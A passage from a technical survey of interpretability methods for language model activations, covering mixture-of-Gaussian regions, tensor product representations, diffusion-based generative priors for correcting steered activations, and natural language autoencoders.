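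To steer with a region, they moved an activation part of the way towards its centre, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ. To steer with an SAE, they added a latent's direction as usual. They tested 250 random centres or latents at each of two layers per model, starting from the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuation fitted the concept and how fluent it was, and the score combined both ratings at the best steering strength. In Gemma, the centres' median score was about twice that of the SAEs. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although the centres did less well at the earlier layer.

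The centres and the latents represented different concepts, so some of the gain could come from the centres' themes being easier to write about. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting each part by its length. The mixtures scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29 on 50 activations per method, but the standards differed. A latent counted as interpretable if its existing label fitted the context, while a mixture's offset counted if the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a theme that the farthest points lacked. The mixture's reconstruction also has only two main parts, a centre and an offset.

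Assuming regions works badly for properties that combine freely. For 20 independent yes-or-no properties, each with its own direction, an SAE needs 20 latents. A region with ten directions can represent ten of the properties as movement within the region, but the other ten have 1,024 combinations, each needing its own region. The weekday circle causes a different problem. A single region can hold the circle's plane, but a Gaussian cloud is densest at its centre, where no weekday lies.

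Shafran and colleagues also point out that a mixture describes only the parts of activation space that its training data covered. It assigns an unusual activation to the nearest region even when the fit is poor. Densities learned by deep networks can take more complicated shapes than a sum of Gaussians, but they too depend on their training data.

### Words and their positions

A boat house and a house boat are different things, but if an activation were just the sum of a vector for "boat" and a vector for "house", it would be the same for both. A model could have separate directions for "boat in first place" and "boat in second place", but the two directions would be unrelated. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that networks build such directions from two reusable parts, a vector for the content and a vector for its role in a structure.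 It uses the tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed for neural networks in 1990.

The tensor product of two vectors is a grid containing every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. Suppose "boat" is (1, 2) and "house" is (3, 1), while the role vectors are (1, 0) for first place and (1, 1) for second place. The two words of "boat house" then give these grids:

- "boat" in first place: rows (1, 0) and (2, 0)
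- "house" in second place: rows (3, 3) and (1, 1)

Their sum has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). For "house boat", the sum has the rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), so order matters. Taking the dot product of each row of the first sum with (1, −1) gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is "boat", the first word of "boat house". The vector (0, 1) recovers "house" in the same way. These vectors work because each has a dot product of 1 with its own role vector and 0 with the other.

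In the generative story for activations, each content combines with its role, the grids add up, and a linear map turns the total into an activation:

x = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, f is a content and r is a role. Zhang and McCoy specify by hand which contents and roles each input has. They then learn the vectors, along with W and b, by minimising the squared error between this formula's output and the activations of a frozen network.

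They tested the account on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The formula explained at least 90% of the variance in three models that produce sentence embeddings (vectors meant to summarise a sentence), and 64% to 74% in three language models. They also edited the language models' activations, shifting them by the difference the formula predicts in order to make a model treat "actor" as the subject instead of "linguist". Across layers and token positions, the effects of these edits correlated at more than 0.999 with those of swapping in activations from a real sentence.

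The fit by itself is weak evidence for shared parts. The sentences contain 82 different words and the content vectors have at least 128 dimensions, so the 82 vectors can all be linearly independent. W can then map each of the 159 word–role pairs to an unrelated direction. The formula could therefore fit a network that has no connection between "chef" as a subject and "chef" as an object.

### Combinations missing from training

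Zhang and McCoy's generalisation test addresses this problem. They removed every training sentence that had any of seven nouns, such as "professor", as its subject, or any of seven others, such as "engineer", as its object. Predicting an activation for "professor" as a subject then required combining information from sentences with "professor" as an object and sentences with other subjects. The formula explained 95.1% of the variance on sentences with the missing combinations, averaged over the three embedding models, compared with 97.3% on other test sentences. If the formula had used unrelated directions for the two roles, the training sentences would have provided no information about the missing combinations.

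The small drop does not show that all of this information is tied to a role, because any part of the activation that represented "professor" the same way wherever it appeared would also carry over to the new sentences.

The test with digit sequences is stricter because order matters to the output. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They withheld one number from each position, then replaced the network's activation with the formula's prediction. For sequences containing a withheld pair of number and position, the network still produced the correct output 94% of the time on average, ranging from 100% for the simplest type of network to 82% for another type on the copying task. The formula therefore captured how these networks combine a number with its position. The evidence is weaker for the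 language models because the sentence test was reported only for embedding models. The formula also fit the language models less well.

These findings are compatible with sparse sums of directions. Zhang and McCoy built SAEs directly from their formula, with one latent for each of the 159 pairs, and these SAEs explained 92% to 99% of the variance. Their account also assumes that the directions for subjects and objects share a set of content vectors. This is a stronger assumption than the SAE's, and the missing combinations could have shown it to be false.

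Three roles would not be enough for more complicated sentences. For example, "the actor who called the chef will help the judge" and "the actor who helped the judge will call the chef" have the same subject, verbs and objects if we ignore tense, so their sums would be identical. More detailed roles could distinguish them, but someone would have to choose those roles or find a way to learn them.

### Changing a prior without removing it

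All three alternatives keep some form of sparsity. Temporal feature analysis selects a few latents for the new part of each activation, a mixture describes an activation mainly by one region out of thousands, and each of Zhang and McCoy's sentences uses three of the 159 pairs. Their successes are evidence against treating independent, sparse directions as the only reasonable prior, but each success depends on another prior that researchers chose in advance. On web text, temporal feature analysis and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance but divided the activations very differently. We cannot use reconstruction quality to choose between those divisions, so the difference must come from the methods' assumptions.

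## Diffusion models of activations

A diffusion model learns a probability distribution by learning to remove noise added to samples from it. Many image generators are diffusion models, since no short formula describes which arrays of pixels look like photographs. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on language model activations in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. Their method, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), has no dictionary and no list of regions or roles, and they present it as free of structural assumptions.

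Luo and colleagues use the trained GLP to correct activations that steering has distorted, and they treat its internal neurons as a new set of candidate features. They make little use of the new activations that the GLP can generate.

### Learning to remove noise

Luo and colleagues first rescale every coordinate of the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training then mixes a real activation z₀ with ε, a vector of random numbers from a standard bell curve:

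z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The noise level t runs from 0, where z_t is the real activation, to 1, where it is pure noise. As t rises, z_t moves in a straight line at the constant velocity ε − z₀. A neural network û sees only z_t and t, and has to predict this velocity:

loss = average of ‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

This form of diffusion is known as flow matching.

Suppose activations were single numbers, with z₀ = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.25. Then z_t is 1.25 and the velocity is −3. Given the velocity, the noise can be removed exactly, since 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2. But z₀ = 1 and ε = 2 also give 1.25, with a velocity of 1. Because 1.25 could have come from either pair, or from many others, the network's best prediction is the average velocity over all such pairs, weighted by how likely each one is. To predict this average accurately, the network has to learn which activations are common.

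To generate an activation, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves to t = 0 in small steps. A step from t to a slightly lower level t′ is:

z_t′ = z_t + (t′ − t) û(z_t, t)

The network is a stack of MLP blocks like those in Llama 3. Each block is twice as wide as the activation, and its inner layer is twice as wide as the block. The network needs no attention heads because it processes each token's activation separately, as a standard SAE does.

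Luo and colleagues trained the GLPs on a billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, as they processed web pages. They trained four GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for Llama 1B, and one with 3.4 billion for Llama 8B. The largest GLP for Llama 1B has more than twice as many parameters as the language model, although it covers only one of that model's 16 layers.

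### How closely the samples match

People can judge a generated image by looking at it, but a generated activation is an unlabelled list of thousands of numbers. Luo and colleagues therefore used the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of samples. In one dimension, for sets with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is:

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The comparison used 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. Two sets of real activations also differ slightly by chance, and that difference is the lowest distance the diffusion model can be expected to reach.

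| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (real against real) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP, largest model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The GLP closed about 82% of the gap between the SAE and the floor for Llama 1B, but only about 23% for Llama 8B. The GLP's size mattered less than this difference, since even the smallest GLP for Llama 1B reached 0.68.

Luo and colleagues describe the comparison as generous to the SAE, because the SAE started from real activations and the GLP from noise. But the comparison also puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because reconstructions that leave out part of every activation usually vary less than the originals. This increases the Fréchet distance even if each reconstruction is close to its original. A generator does not have to match particular activations, so it can reproduce their overall spread without this loss of variation.

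The larger problem is that the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A single Gaussian fitted to the activations would score close to the floor, and so beat the GLP, even if the real activations formed thousands of clusters or curves. Although the distance can expose a bad generator, a low score doesn't show that a generator has learned more than a Gaussian would.

Luo and colleagues also plotted generated and real activations along the two directions in which real activations vary most. With about 20 or more sampling steps, the two sets were hard to tell apart. SAE reconstructions were also hard to tell apart from real activations, so this test does little to distinguish between the methods.

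The training loss depends on the whole distribution, though its absolute value is hard to read. Always guessing zero gives a loss of about 2 per coordinate. If activations were Gaussian, the lowest possible loss in a direction with standard deviation s would be

πs/2

This comes to about 1.57 when every direction has a standard deviation of 1. The fitted floor for Llama 1B is only 0.52, but uneven variance across directions could explain some of the difference. If a tenth of the directions had a standard deviation of 3 and the rest had 1/3, the average variance would still be 1, but the lowest possible loss would fall to 0.94. A Gaussian model's loss on the same activations would show how much of the GLP's success depends on structure that a covariance matrix can't describe. Luo and colleagues do not make that comparison.

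### Scaling with compute

The loss on Llama 1B activations fell smoothly as Luo and colleagues used more computation. Where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the best loss for a given C was about

loss = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

The first term is the estimated floor. Since 2^(1/0.169) is about 60, halving the gap to the floor takes 60 times the compute. The largest Llama 1B model used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives a gap of 0.24. Using 60 times as many would lower the predicted loss from 0.76 to 0.64. The longest training run in the study took 5.6 days on one GPU, so if the trend continues, the next halving would take little compute by the standards of language models.

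The trend matters because the GLPs with lower loss also did better at steering and probing. Researchers could therefore improve the method by training larger models on more activations, without guessing a better dictionary structure. SAEs also reconstruct better as they grow, but a larger dictionary may split or absorb more features.

The rate of improvement may differ between networks. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) trained GLPs on ESM-2, a family of models that read amino acid sequences instead of words. For a small ESM-2 model with 8 million parameters, the exponent was 0.056 instead of 0.169. At that rate, halving the gap would take more than 200,000 times the compute. The runs covered only about a tenfold range of compute, too little to estimate the floor, and Hinjos and Urcelay treat the fit as a description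 of their data, not a law.

### Reconstruction from a half-noised copy

The usual test of reconstructions measures how much they raise the language model's loss. A GLP has no encoder or code to produce reconstructions, so Luo and colleagues mixed each activation with noise to t = 0.5, denoised it with the GLP in 20 steps, and put the result back into Llama 8B. On 2,048 web texts, this raised the loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a public SAE's reconstructions. Both methods also worked on the version of Llama 8B trained to follow instructions, although neither was trained on its activations. The loss rose by 0.086 with the GLP and 0.222 with the SAE.

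The GLP's result depends on how much of the activation survives the noise. At t = 0.5, the network sees

z_t = ½z₀ + ½ε

The signal and the noise have the same variance in each coordinate, so each coordinate can carry at most ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit. An activation with 4,096 coordinates can therefore carry at most 2,048 bits through the noise. Identifying each active latent in an SAE with 131,072 latents takes 17 bits. If recording its strength takes 7 more, 2,048 bits can describe about 85 active latents.

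The true amount of information is lower, because the variance is uneven across directions. Still, the GLP receives a noisy copy of the activation it is reconstructing, in which the directions with the most variance remain fairly clear. Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE does worse because its reconstructions are less like real activations. The GLP may also have received more information. Comparing the two methods with matched bits, at several noise levels and values of L0, would help separate these explanations.

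### Correcting a steered activation

Stronger steering usually makes the intended concept more obvious in the output, but beyond some point the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. A common explanation is that the edited activation has left the activation manifold, the region of activation space that real inputs produce. The later layers then receive a vector unlike anything they processed in training.

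Luo and colleagues correct such off-manifold activations with SDEdit, a technique from image editing. They add the steering vector as usual, mix the edited activation with noise to t = 0.5, and run the GLP's sampler back to t = 0. The noise hides small details, and the GLP replaces them with details typical of real activations. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the edit.

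A one-dimensional case shows how much survives. Suppose real activations follow a standard bell curve and an edit has produced the value 6, which is six standard deviations from the mean. Mixing it with noise to t = 0.5 gives

3 + 0.5ε

At this noise level, real activations have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The sampler has to stretch them back to a standard deviation of 1, so it divides every value by 0.71. The edited value becomes

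(3 + 0.5ε)/0.71 ≈ 4.2 + 0.7ε

The correction therefore moves the edit to 4.2 on average, with a spread of 0.7. This is closer to typical activations but still far out in the tail of the bell curve. Noising to t = 0.7 would bring the average down to 2.4, and noising to t = 0.3 would leave it at 5.5.

If every direction shrank by the same share, the correction would be no better than a weaker edit. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For Gaussian activations with standard deviation s in a given direction, the share of the edit that survives noising to t = 0.5 is

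s/√(s² + 1)

| Standard deviation of real activations | Share of the edit that survives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 95% |

If an edit adds 3 in the widest of these directions and 3 in the narrowest, the correction reduces those changes to about 2.8 and 0.3. It shrinks a change more in directions where real activations vary less.

The correction treats the rest of the activation the same way. If a network stores a property in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correction keeps only a tenth of the property's original value and replaces the rest with random variation. The same would happen to the weekday circle if it were small compared with the noise. The GLP might learn that the centre of the circle is empty and move an edited activation out to the ring, but the noise could have erased the information about which day it started from.

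### Results on steering

Luo and colleagues tested the correction in three settings. They varied the steering strength and had a language model rate each output for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. They then compared the best concept scores at each level of fluency.

In the first setting, they steered Llama 8B along 500 randomly chosen SAE directions and rated the outputs against the latents' existing labels. The correction gave higher concept scores at the same fluency. An SAE direction with a reasonable label can therefore fail at steering because the edited activation is unrealistic.

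The outputs were still often poor. In one example, the prompt asked the model to solve a cubic equation, and the latent was labelled as responding to proper nouns and significant dates. With the SAE direction alone, the model produced a long list of lettered answer options. With the correction, it invented a history of the equation, full of dates, which fits the label better but doesn't solve the equation.

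In the second setting, they steered the instruction-trained Llama 8B towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The GLP had learned only from the base model's activations, but it improved the trade-off between concept and fluency for all three traits.

In the third setting, Luo and colleagues steered Llama 1B toward positive sentiment and compared GLPs of different sizes. Steering worked better with GLPs trained with more compute. These averages cover only steering vectors at least as long as the average activation, where the correction helped most. In a larger test on Llama 8B, with 1,000 opening phrases and a separate sentiment classifier, the correction improved the trade-off for both positive and negative sentiment.

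The one-dimensional case suggests that a corrected edit has to start stronger to have the same effect. In Luo and colleagues' examples, steering toward evil at strength 3.0 with the correction produced text as fluent as steering at strength 2.0 without it. For sentiment, the matching strengths were 1.6 with the correction and 1.2 without it. But weakening the edit can't fully explain the better trade-off, because the uncorrected results already included weaker edits.

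Luo and colleagues compared the correction with uncorrected steering, but not with simpler repairs. For example, adding a long steering vector makes the activation longer, and rescaling the activation to its original length might restore some fluency without a diffusion model.

The work on proteins partly fills this gap, because Hinjos and Urcelay rescaled every edited activation to its original length, whether or not they applied the correction. They steered the 8-million-parameter model to make proteins more or less water-repelling, replacing 10% of the amino acids in each of 30 rounds. At a moderate steering strength, the difference in hydrophobicity between steering up and steering down was 0.08 without the correction and 1.58 with it, on a standard scale. Charge and predicted instability showed similar gains. The benefit in this model therefore does not come only from restoring the length.

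They also found that, as a side effect, the correction made proteins more water-repelling even without steering, whether the proteins started low or high on the scale. Resampling without the correction moved both groups towards the middle. The correction pulls activations towards what is typical under the GLP, and typical activations favour amino acids such as leucine and valine. A corrected language model might likewise drift towards common topics or styles, so experiments should include a control that applies the correction without steering.

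### What counts as on-manifold

In a strict sense, nearly every edited activation is off the manifold. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce. The activations that prompts can produce are isolated points.

A GLP can't close these gaps. It adds continuous random noise, so the chance that its output exactly matches one of those points is zero. Its corrected activations are on-manifold only in the weaker sense that they resemble real ones closely enough for the GLP to assign them high probability.

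The GLP's loss measures this resemblance, and Luo and colleagues suggest using it to flag unusual activations. In the protein model, the loss rose from 0.87 without steering to 1.74 at the strongest setting, and one pass of the correction brought it back to 0.94. But this loss comes from the same GLP that made the correction, so the low value mainly shows that the sampler worked.

As a more independent test, Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2. Proteins from corrected steering had no more typical activations than those from uncorrected steering, so a realistic activation at one layer did not guarantee a realistic protein. The finished proteins also looked less likely than the starting ones to fold into a stable shape. Predicted fold confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 across the groups of starting proteins and fell to between 0.23 and 0.32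 after 30 rounds of replacement. This happened even without steering or correction, so Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the drop to the replacement procedure and not the GLP.

They also tried to steer towards structural motifs by fixing single SAE latents at high values. Of four motifs, only the helix improved consistently. A helix depends on amino acids close together in the sequence, while the other three motifs require distant parts to fit together, a task poorly suited to editing each position separately.

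### Meta-neurons

Removing noise well requires a GLP to recognise what kind of activation it is looking at. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for concepts in its internal units, which they call meta-neurons. For an input z to one of the GLP's blocks, leaving out the adjustment for the noise level, a meta-neuron's value is

SiLU(a·z) × (b·z)

Here a and b are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. An SAE latent depends on one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, whereas a meta-neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input's coordinates. In later blocks, that input has already passed through several layers of computation.

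They read the meta-neurons by adding a little noise to an activation (t = 0.1) and running it through the GLP once. They compared the meta-neurons with other units on 113 yes-or-no tasks covering language, geography, public figures, biology and mathematics. For each task, they chose the 512 units whose average values differed most between the two answers. They fitted a simple classifier to each unit, picked the best classifier on validation data, and tested it on new examples. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

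| Llama 8B | Units to choose from | Best single unit | All units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Coordinates of the activation | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP meta-neurons | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The ranking was the same for Llama 1B, where the single-unit scores were 0.70 for the SAE, 0.77 for the coordinates, 0.79 for the MLP neurons and 0.84 for the GLP. The Llama 1B meta-neurons scored higher than the ordinary neurons of Llama 8B.

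A method with more units has more chances to match a task by luck. This could have helped the GLP on Llama 1B, where it had 196,608 units and the SAE had 16,384. It can't explain the result on Llama 8B, where the GLP had fewer units than the SAE and still scored higher.

The GLP also had the advantages of being many layers deep and, on Llama 8B, having 3.4 billion parameters compared with the SAE's 1 billion. A deep network trained on another task might also produce good single units, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the distribution. The scores rose as the GLPs' diffusion loss fell, which suggests that better denoising goes with better units, but compute also increased.

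The last column of the table shows that when a probe could use all the units, the meta-neurons did no better than the raw activations. The GLP had concentrated information from many coordinates into single units, but it had not found information that was otherwise inaccessible to a linear probe. The SAE did worst in both comparisons, so its code had lost some of the information the tasks required.

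Hinjos and Urcelay tested this interpretation. For 110 annotations of amino acids, such as whether they belong to a particular motif, the best meta-neuron averaged 0.90 for the small ESM-2 model and 0.93 for one with 650 million parameters, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the best SAE latents. But a linear combination of SAE latents could predict most of a winning meta-neuron's activity, with a median R² of 0.76 for the small model and 0.73 for the larger one.

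They then let a probe use up to 20 SAE latents at once. On the annotations where a GLP meta-neuron had beaten the SAE, this probe matched the meta-neuron on 94 of 104 in the small model and 101 of 105 in the larger one. The SAE therefore contained nearly all of the same information, but spread across more latents. On ten continuous properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight, the GLP did better than the SAE in the small model and about as well in the larger one.

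Concentration is useful to a researcher who wants to monitor one concept with one number, but it is weaker evidence about how the language model works. A GLP can combine "French" and "legal" into a unit for French legal text even if the language model never uses that combination. The information must be in the activation, but the GLP may have created its arrangement into meta-neurons.

Meta-neurons also need labels, which can mislead in the same way as labels for SAE latents. Luo and colleagues found a meta-neuron that identified baseball players with an AUC of 0.99, and all three of its top texts were about baseball. The best meta-neuron for detecting contradictions between two sentences had an AUC of 0.74, and its label is less convincing. Its top texts included "But the true lesson of the Vietnam War" and a remark that yellow is a lovely colour except as pollen. These contain a contrast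 or change of direction, but not necessarily a logical contradiction.

The controls that exposed weaknesses in SAEs would also be informative for GLPs. Training GLPs from different seeds could show whether the same meta-neurons recur. Training a GLP on the activations of a randomly initialised language model could show how many of the high scores depend on anything the language model has learned.

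### Later models of activations

Luo and colleagues name three main limits of their method. It models each token's activation separately, it mostly covers one layer, and it receives no information beyond the noised activation.

The second limit is the easiest to relax. A single GLP was trained on all 16 layers of Llama 1B, with each activation's layer number given as an input. Its Fréchet distance on the middle layer was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a model trained on that layer alone. One model can therefore cover the whole network, though less accurately. But it treats the layers as separate samples, so it can't represent how one layer's activation leads to the next.

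Modelling single tokens has the same drawback as the SAE's prior over time. A GLP models how common activations are in general, but not how likely they are after a particular paragraph. A correction could therefore replace an unusual activation that fits its context with a common one that doesn't.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) models one such dependence between tokens. It predicts the average activation of a language model's answer from the model's activations while reading the prompt. The prediction is a distribution, because the language model chooses tokens at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. The training data contains 500,000 prompts with four answers each, and the language model is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model.

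They also compared a flow-matching model with a Gaussian, a comparison that is missing for GLP. Their energy score measures how well a predicted distribution fits the actual answers, and lower scores are better.

| Test prompts | Gaussian | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.0669 | 0.0675 |
| WeirdChat (unusual AI behaviour) | 0.0698 | 0.0685 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.1033 | 0.1003 |

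The differences are small, and neither model is consistently better. On prompts from the training source, the Gaussian was also better at ranking prompts by how varied their answers were, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.69. The more flexible model therefore brought little benefit in this task. This result may not apply to GLP, because averages over many tokens tend to look more Gaussian than individual activations, and knowing the prompt removes much of the variation. Still, it is a good reason to include a Gaussian baseline.

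The third limit affects steering most. Once noise is added to an edited activation, the GLP cannot separate the edit from what came from the original text. Luo and colleagues suggest also giving the model the clean activation, so that less information is lost. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) conditions a flow-matching model on a written description of the desired behaviour, and runs the flow backwards from the original activation instead of adding random noise. Running the flow exactly backwards and then forwards under the same description would return the original activation, so the edit comes entirely from changing the description.

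Another approach moves activations from one distribution to another without passing through pure noise. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) learns a flow from the activations of long-winded reasoning to those of concise reasoning. Adding a fixed steering vector can match only the means of the two distributions, while a flow can also change the shape of the first. The paper reports that a few activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which kept the flow from learning useful structure and could push steered activations towards infinity. Generative models of activations can therefore depend heavily on how researchers rescale the data beforehand.

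Researchers who already know which variable they want to change may not need a model of the whole distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curve or surface to the activations for related concepts, such as the days of the week, and steers along it. On questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", this moved the outputs smoothly from one concept to the next. Steering in a straight line produced outputs much less like the model's normal ones. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface with an autoencoder, without concept labels.

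Such a path gives the researcher explicit control over a variable and shows how the variable's values are arranged. Researchers can apply GLP's correction to any edit, but the information about which activations are realistic is stored in a network with billions of parameters that itself needs interpretation.

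## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) puts information about an activation into ordinary text, whereas what a GLP learns about activations stays inside a network that people can't read. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The text serves as the code, as the list of active latents does in an SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that nobody has to label a learned dictionary afterwards, because the code is already in English.

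Text can serve as a code for activations because language models already convert text into activations. Suppose a model has read part of a contract in French. Its activation will reflect the language and the legal subject matter, since both help predict the next word. If the model instead reads "This is a contract in French", its activation will be different but will probably also reflect French and law. The reconstructor has to learn to map the activation that a description produces to the one that the original text produced.

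This design does not assume that features are directions or that only a few are active at once. In principle, a description can mention a position on a curve, or who did what to whom, as easily as a topic. But a description can convey only what the two models have learned to express in words.

### From answering questions to describing activations

Earlier methods trained language models to answer questions about activations. For *LatentQA* (2026, first released in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt created training data by giving a model unusual instructions. In one example, the model reads "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The question about its activations is "How will the assistant speak?", and the answer is "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues used 16,732 examples to train a copy of the model to answer such questions from the activations. In some examples, they gave the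 copy only the activations for the words after the instruction, so it couldn't simply read "pirate" from that word's own activation.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training to about a million examples and added yes-or-no questions about texts. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the model receives the activations for 1 to 20 tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. The resulting models, which they call activation oracles, can answer questions quite unlike those in their training, but they often answer even when they have little basis for it.

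*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) kept a sparse dictionary. Its encoder reduces each activation to 16 of 32,768 learned concepts, and a language model has to answer questions from those concepts alone, so a researcher can check which concepts were available to it. The encoder and the language model were first trained to predict 16 tokens of text from the concepts for the preceding 16. The concepts had better label scores than SAE latents with less than 36 million tokens of training data, but SAEs with 50 active latents scored higher with more data.

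Question answering requires training examples with known answers, and researchers later have to know what to ask. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (March 2026) avoids both requirements by training one model to describe an activation freely and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. This is like checking a translation by translating it back. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, the Consistency Lens, in 2023.

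Chalnev trained the pair on middle-layer activations from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and limited descriptions to 128 tokens. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. When Chalnev compared each rebuilt activation with a pool of 1,000 real ones, the closest match was the original 95.7% of the time.

The descriptions were still vague. For a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. On all six tasks, a linear probe on the activation at the last token did better than a language model that read the description. For example, the probe identified the sentiment of a text 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the language model. In an arithmetic test with two-digit answers, a probe could always recover the first digit, but that digit appeared in only 52% of the descriptions. A description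 can therefore be specific enough to pick out one activation from a thousand and still leave out information that a probe can easily read.

### From activation to text and back

Anthropic researchers developed the same approach independently and applied it to much larger models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and for several open models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, accompanied the release of the code and the open-model NLAs. An NLA processes an activation in four steps:

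1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads a text. The researchers take its activation h at one token and one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network in most of the Claude experiments, and rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a language model with the same architecture as the target, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token. Instead of looking up the usual vector for that token, the verbalizer uses h multiplied by a constant.
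3. The verbalizer writes an explanation z, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes.
4. The reconstructor, which is a copy of the target without the layers after the one that produced h, reads z inside another fixed prompt. It takes its own activation r at the last token and computes ĥ = Mr + c, where M is a learned matrix and c is a learned offset.

The verbalizer receives only one activation, without the original text. The activation goes where the vector for a word would normally go.

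The constant in step 2 affects how well this works. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a value near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is much larger than an ordinary token vector's length. They suspect that the verbalizer's early layers change a long vector less before it reaches later layers that can interpret it, but they have not studied this closely.

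Step 4 needs the matrix and offset because r is the reconstructor's state after reading a prompt containing a description, while h is the target's state after reading the original text.

Training tries to minimise the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that the comparison ignores the length of the reconstruction too. If both vectors have length 1, their squared error is

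‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Chalnev's cosine of 0.8 would give an error of 0.4. But this does not correspond to a single FVE, because FVE compares the error with that of guessing the mean activation. If the mean has length m, guessing it gives an average error of 1 − m². An error of 0.4 therefore means an FVE of 0.6 if m = 0 but only 0.22 if m = 0.7. Activations that all point in roughly the same direction can have high cosines with their reconstructions even when the text conveys little about how they differ.

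### Training the two models

The reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from their explanations, using regression with a squared-error loss.

The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a sequence of discrete words. A small change in its weights makes "rabbit" slightly more or less probable, but it can't move the written word slightly closer to "mouse". We therefore can't backpropagate the error through the text to find how each weight should change, as we can through the numerical code of an SAE.

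Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, with a reward based on the negative squared error. For the open models, they use GRPO, which samples several explanations of the same activation and compares their rewards. Suppose four explanations lead to errors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training makes the last explanation more probable and the first less probable, while the other two have no effect.

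Both models learn at the same time from the same explanations. At each step, the reconstructor is held fixed while it scores the verbalizer's explanations, and its update does not change the verbalizer's weights.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content, so a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from a reference model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) repeated the method on Qwen3-8B and used the verbalizer from the start of reinforcement learning as the reference.

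Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the reward to reduce the influence of a few activations with very large errors. They later found in informal experiments that training without the logarithm was slower but gave clearer and more coherent explanations at the same FVE.

### Why training starts from Claude's summaries

Both models need a warm start before reinforcement learning. An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, since it has never received one before. If all the sampled explanations are nonsense, the verbalizer can learn little from comparing them. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs learned to reconstruct activations better, but their text became garbled.

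To prepare the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each shortened text that would most help a language model predict what comes next. The last item had to describe the end of the text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.

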